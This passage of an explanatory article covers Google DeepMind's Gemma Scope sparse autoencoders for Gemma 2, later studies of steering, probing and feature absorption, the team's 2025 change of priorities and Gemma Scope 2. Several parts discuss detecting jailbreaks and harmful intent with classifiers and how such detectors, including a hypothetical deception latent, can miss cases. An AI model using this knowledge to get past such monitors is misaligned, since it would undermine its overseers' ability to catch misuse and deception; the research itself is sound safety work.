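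Reconstruction was also easier at the start of a text, with error close to zero on the first token or so and then rising quickly. For attention SAEs the error levelled off after about 100 tokens, while for MLP SAEs it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The team suspected that the two differ because attention draws on earlier text, and so has more information to use as the text gets longer, while MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as recognizing short phrases.

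At a given L0, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but a wider SAE doesn't necessarily represent more concepts. Bricken and colleagues had observed in 2023 that one latent in a narrow SAE often corresponds to several more specialized latents in a wider one, which is called latent splitting or feature splitting. The language model itself may make some of these finer distinctions, while others may come from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the concepts "red" and "triangle" often occur together. An SAE with a latent for each is penalized twice on every red triangle, while an SAE with spare latents can learn a third one for "red triangle" and be penalized only once. Someone who used the "red" latent to find red things might then miss red triangles.

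SAEs had already learned such combinations in toy models, but it was unclear how common they were in language models, or how much harm they did. To help others study this, DeepMind trained SAEs of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288, on the same layer with the same sparsity penalties. These SAEs account for most of the extra widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model.

The team also tested whether the SAEs performed worse on some kinds of text, using parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Delta loss was lowest on a set of mathematics problems, perhaps because they are so formulaic. It was highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little text in languages other than English, which limits their use for studying how Gemma 2 handles those languages.

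Nearly all the SAEs were trained on activations from the base models, which only continue text, but many safety questions concern the chat versions that people use. To test whether the SAEs also work on chat models, the team had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. SAEs from the base model raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model. The gap was larger for the fraction of variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this may be because chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, base-model SAEs could miss those new features without raising the loss much.

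The chat-model SAEs were a weak baseline for this comparison because they were trained on the same kind of documents as the other SAEs, wrapped in chat markers, and not on real conversations with the model. The team suggested training on chats as future work.

### Exploring latents on Neuronpedia

SAE weights contain directions but no explanation of what they represent. To help people interpret them, DeepMind worked with Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom for browsing the latents of many SAEs. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges helped build an interactive introduction for beginners, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which requires no programming. It uses one SAE from the suite, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 71, on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

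A visitor enters some text and sees which latents fire on its tokens. An average of 71 latents fire per token, so a ten-token sentence produces about 700 activations, and it makes sense to start with the strongest. To find out what a latent might represent, the visitor then looks at other texts on which it fires. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the example of a latent that fires on "socks" in "knock their socks off", "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", all of which are idioms.

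Nobody could label 30 million latents this way by hand, so a language model writes most of the labels from the same kind of examples. These automatic labels are useful for searching, but they can be incomplete. For example, latent 518 of an SAE at layer 2 fires on about one token in a thousand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled it as instances of the word "interactive" and related contexts. The latent's Neuronpedia page also lists the tokens that its direction would make more likely if it acted directly on the model's output. "Interactive" comes first, but "Integrated" is close behind and isn't in the label.

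The last step is steering, which *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains with a latent for cats. A researcher increases the latent's strength, runs the decoder, and replaces the model's original activation with the result. If the label is right, the model should start to write about cats. The DeepMind team had already found in April 2024, with its wedding vector, that a sensible label does not guarantee this.

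Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the page for the successor suite, still recommends the original Gemma Scope demo to newcomers.

### The open problems

Nanda listed problems he hoped other researchers would use Gemma Scope to work on. Several concern the SAEs themselves: whether latents in one layer can be matched with latents in the next, why latents split, and how much of an activation's content SAEs miss. Others concern improving SAEs, for instance to handle features that lie on a circle instead of a line, or features spread over several layers.

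The list's questions about circuits include how Gemma 2 2B does addition, and whether transcoders could reveal circuits from the model's weights alone. Such circuits would hold for every input, not just the texts a researcher tried. Other questions on the list are older than SAEs, such as what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and whether a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt is really learning or just activating a circuit it already has.

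Under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", Google DeepMind invited researchers to look for flaws in the method. The questions were whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model or produce combinations of them to satisfy the sparsity penalty, and how well claims that latents are interpretable stand up to closer testing.

The remaining group was about practical uses, such as steering and detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Its heading included the condition "compared to fair baselines". An SAE that detects jailbreaks is of little practical use if a linear probe trained on the same examples does it better with far less compute.

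## What researchers did with Gemma Scope, and DeepMind's change of course, 2024 to 2026

Researchers soon took up several of the problems on Nanda's list. Some used Gemma Scope to study how Gemma 2 works, others found flaws in the SAEs, and by early 2025 several groups had compared SAEs with simpler methods. SAEs did badly enough in these comparisons that DeepMind's team changed its priorities.

### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

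Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied hallucinations that arise from questions about people or things the model has no information about. (Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors, so this was only partly outside work.) They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers then searched Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs in every layer for latents that fired on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types.

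In Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on known names, such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another fires on unknown names, such as the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". To test whether the model uses these latents' directions, the researchers asked its chat version 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined to answer some. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction to its activations, it declined almost all of them and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

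The SAEs were trained on the base model's activations, so chat training seems to have reused a mechanism that already existed. Adding the unknown-name direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it. However, the intervention was strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the activation. The effects were also weaker in the 9B model.

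### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliably latents fire when they should. The researchers chose an easily checked property, the first letter of a word, and examined all of Gemma Scope's Gemma 2 2B residual-stream SAEs that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. At layer 3, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score as a detector is 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word.

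Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" instead. Its direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and it fires about five times as strongly on this word as latent 6510 would, which makes up for the component's small size. Switching latent 1085 off greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers had already removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

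Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption. As with the red triangle, an SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by using one latent instead of two. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a broader one, the broader feature's latent stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

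The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counted only cases where a single latent took over completely, so it probably underestimates absorption. Absorption matters most when someone wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent for deception could look right in all the examples a researcher checked and still miss particular kinds of deception.

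Absorption also complicates circuit analysis, because a circuit may run through many specific latents instead of one general one. The open-source circuit-tracer library supports circuit analysis on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's transcoders. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that one transcoder latent's direct effect on another is linear if the attention patterns stay fixed. Software can therefore calculate how much each earlier latent contributed to a later one, draw the contributions as a graph, and remove the latents that had little influence on the model's prediction.

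### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make a chat model write about a topic. They compared the simplest, asking it to, with fine-tuning and several kinds of steering. For each test, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, using residual-stream SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model.

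A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in text, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

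| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

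The choice of concepts favoured SAEs in one respect, since each concept came from the label of an existing latent. But many of the labels were evidently poor. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, most of the gap in detection disappeared. Steering didn't improve, though. Linear probes detected concepts very well but steered even worse than SAEs, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept isn't necessarily good for steering.

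Wu and colleagues wondered whether better labels would help SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each latent's activity on a post predicted the post's tags, and kept the best matches, up to 50 per forum. They used these latents, from Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32, to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For several forums, the steering score was close to the one AxBench had reported for LoRA, but below the score for prompting.

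This is the most favourable recent evidence for steering with SAEs, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with the latents and kept those with clear labels, whereas someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a latent for that concept.

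Better labels did help. SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on how well responses included the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

### Probing compared with standard classifiers

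A linear probe is hard to beat when there are plenty of accurately labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues thought SAEs might help when the examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. They reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn noise. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-authored this study.

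The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. For comparison, the team trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations. To imitate a researcher's choice of method, it picked the classifier that did best on validation data and tested it on separate data, first choosing from only the standard methods and then with SAE probes added.

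With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

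SAE probes made one promising gain, but most of it disappeared in a fairer comparison. The main tests used only a text's last token. When SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, the share of tasks they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against a standard probe that could also use the whole text. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that SAEs had repeatedly looked good until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

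They also found that newer SAE designs were at best marginally better for probing than older ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Designs such as JumpReLU had improved reconstruction at a given L0, but on this evidence that did not make SAEs more useful as classifiers.

### DeepMind's March 2025 study

Meanwhile, DeepMind's team was running its own test on a safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts from the layer 20 activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier.

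Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 more from different datasets with different jailbreaks to see whether they had learned to recognize harmful intent or only quirks of the training prompts. The team expected classifiers that used one or a few latents to do especially well on this test.

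The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. An AUROC of 0.999 means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe would rank the harmful one higher about 999 times in 1,000. Classifiers using a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

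One possible reason was that Gemma Scope's chat-model SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, so they might have lacked latents that matter in chats. The team fine-tuned SAEs on real chat responses, but this closed only about half of the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chats gave similar results.

Another experiment showed that the SAEs were losing relevant information. The team trained a linear probe on SAE reconstructions and compared it with one trained on the real activations. The reconstruction probe's AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

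Lost information may be only part of the explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Or an SAE may represent misleading patterns as clearly as the relevant concepts, so a classifier would not necessarily favor the relevant ones. The team suspected a mixture of causes.

Smith and colleagues reported that researchers at Anthropic had obtained a slightly better result for SAEs when detecting misuse related to biology. Anthropic's classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helped it pick up evidence scattered through the text. The same technique made little difference in DeepMind's test, perhaps because the model gathers information about harmful intent at the end of the prompt. The result from Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that a standard probe with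 access to the whole prompt might remove much of the advantage Anthropic found for SAEs.

SAEs did help DeepMind's team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. Because the corrected data also helped the linear probe, the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

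Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in public datasets, including ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. They could also find these flaws without an SAE, by checking which ordinary texts a linear probe scored highest. But Kantamneni and Engels found the search much easier with SAEs and Neuronpedia, and doubted that the probe method would work if the misleading pattern were only the second or third most important one.

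### What the team concluded, and the replies

After these results, DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for a time. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. It turned to other topics, including what changes inside a model during further training, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

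The team still considered SAEs promising for investigating unexplained behaviour in models, and it did not conclude that everyone should stop working on them. For future SAE research, it recommended studying the method's limitations rather than pursuing better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the main aim of its own two designs in 2024.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in an exchange he later reposted that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. He thought the probing experiment really tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. Nanda replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so a large gap between SAEs and linear probes still counted against SAEs. He added that the team had also based its decision on failures in steering and in removing knowledge from models, flaws such as absorption, and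 the shortage of convincing successes.

Marks also thought that some of the evidence should lower people's expectations of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. He reasoned that if a method that requires no understanding of the model does a task better, the task didn't need interpretability. He counted linear probes among such methods when researchers use them only as classifiers. A probe that reveals flaws in a dataset is different, because the researcher is using it to interpret something. Its success favors another interpretability method over SAEs.

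Unlike SAEs, linear probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. Tom McGrath argued in the same exchange that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, is the only way to learn something new about a model. Nanda agreed that finding unexpected concepts remained promising, but the team had tested the original hope of a complete and precise breakdown of the model's activations.

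Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding the unexpected. He saw more value in cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies may rely on gender if gender and occupation coincide throughout the training data. Marks and colleagues had reduced this reliance by removing the latents that seemed to represent gender. Simply deleting gendered words was later found to work too. Marks agreed that this made the demonstration less impressive, but he did not accept that it refuted the general argument.

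### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, nine months after announcing its change of course, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger suite that covers all five sizes of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer, whereas the original suite covered only three layers of Gemma 2 27B. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first.

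Several changes respond to problems with the original. Each SAE for a base model now has a counterpart fine-tuned on the chat model's own responses to users' prompts, the method the team had settled on in its March study. The team also used a version of its penalty on very frequent latents, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. To reduce absorption, the team used Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. It arranges the latents in groups of increasing size, each of which contains the one before, and requires every group to reconstruct the activation by itself:

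L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group, x̂₂ the one from the next, and so on. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent stays off on "short", x̂₁ lacks the information about the first letter, because the "short" latent can't supply it. Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty, but the error in x̂₁ offsets that reduction.

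Google DeepMind's public announcement said Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". The team's own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, said more cautiously that earlier work had found that the technique reduces absorption. The evaluation section of the technical paper doesn't measure absorption in the new SAEs, and the paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with latent splitting, a related problem.

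Gemma Scope 2 also adds tools for circuit analysis. A model may spread one feature over several layers, and separate SAEs then represent it several times. The release therefore includes crosscoders, which learn a shared set of latents for four layers. For the two smallest models, it also has cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. In the team's tests, circuit graphs made with cross-layer transcoders generally accounted for the same share of influence on a prediction with fewer latents than graphs made with single-layer transcoders.

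Releasing the second suite is consistent with the team's position in March, when it had stopped prioritizing SAE research but still expected people to find uses for SAEs. McDougall and colleagues said they were encouraged by others' research with the first suite, and pointed to a surge of work using SAEs to trace circuits. They were interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but less excited about new SAE designs. Their list of open problems also includes the need for more practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.
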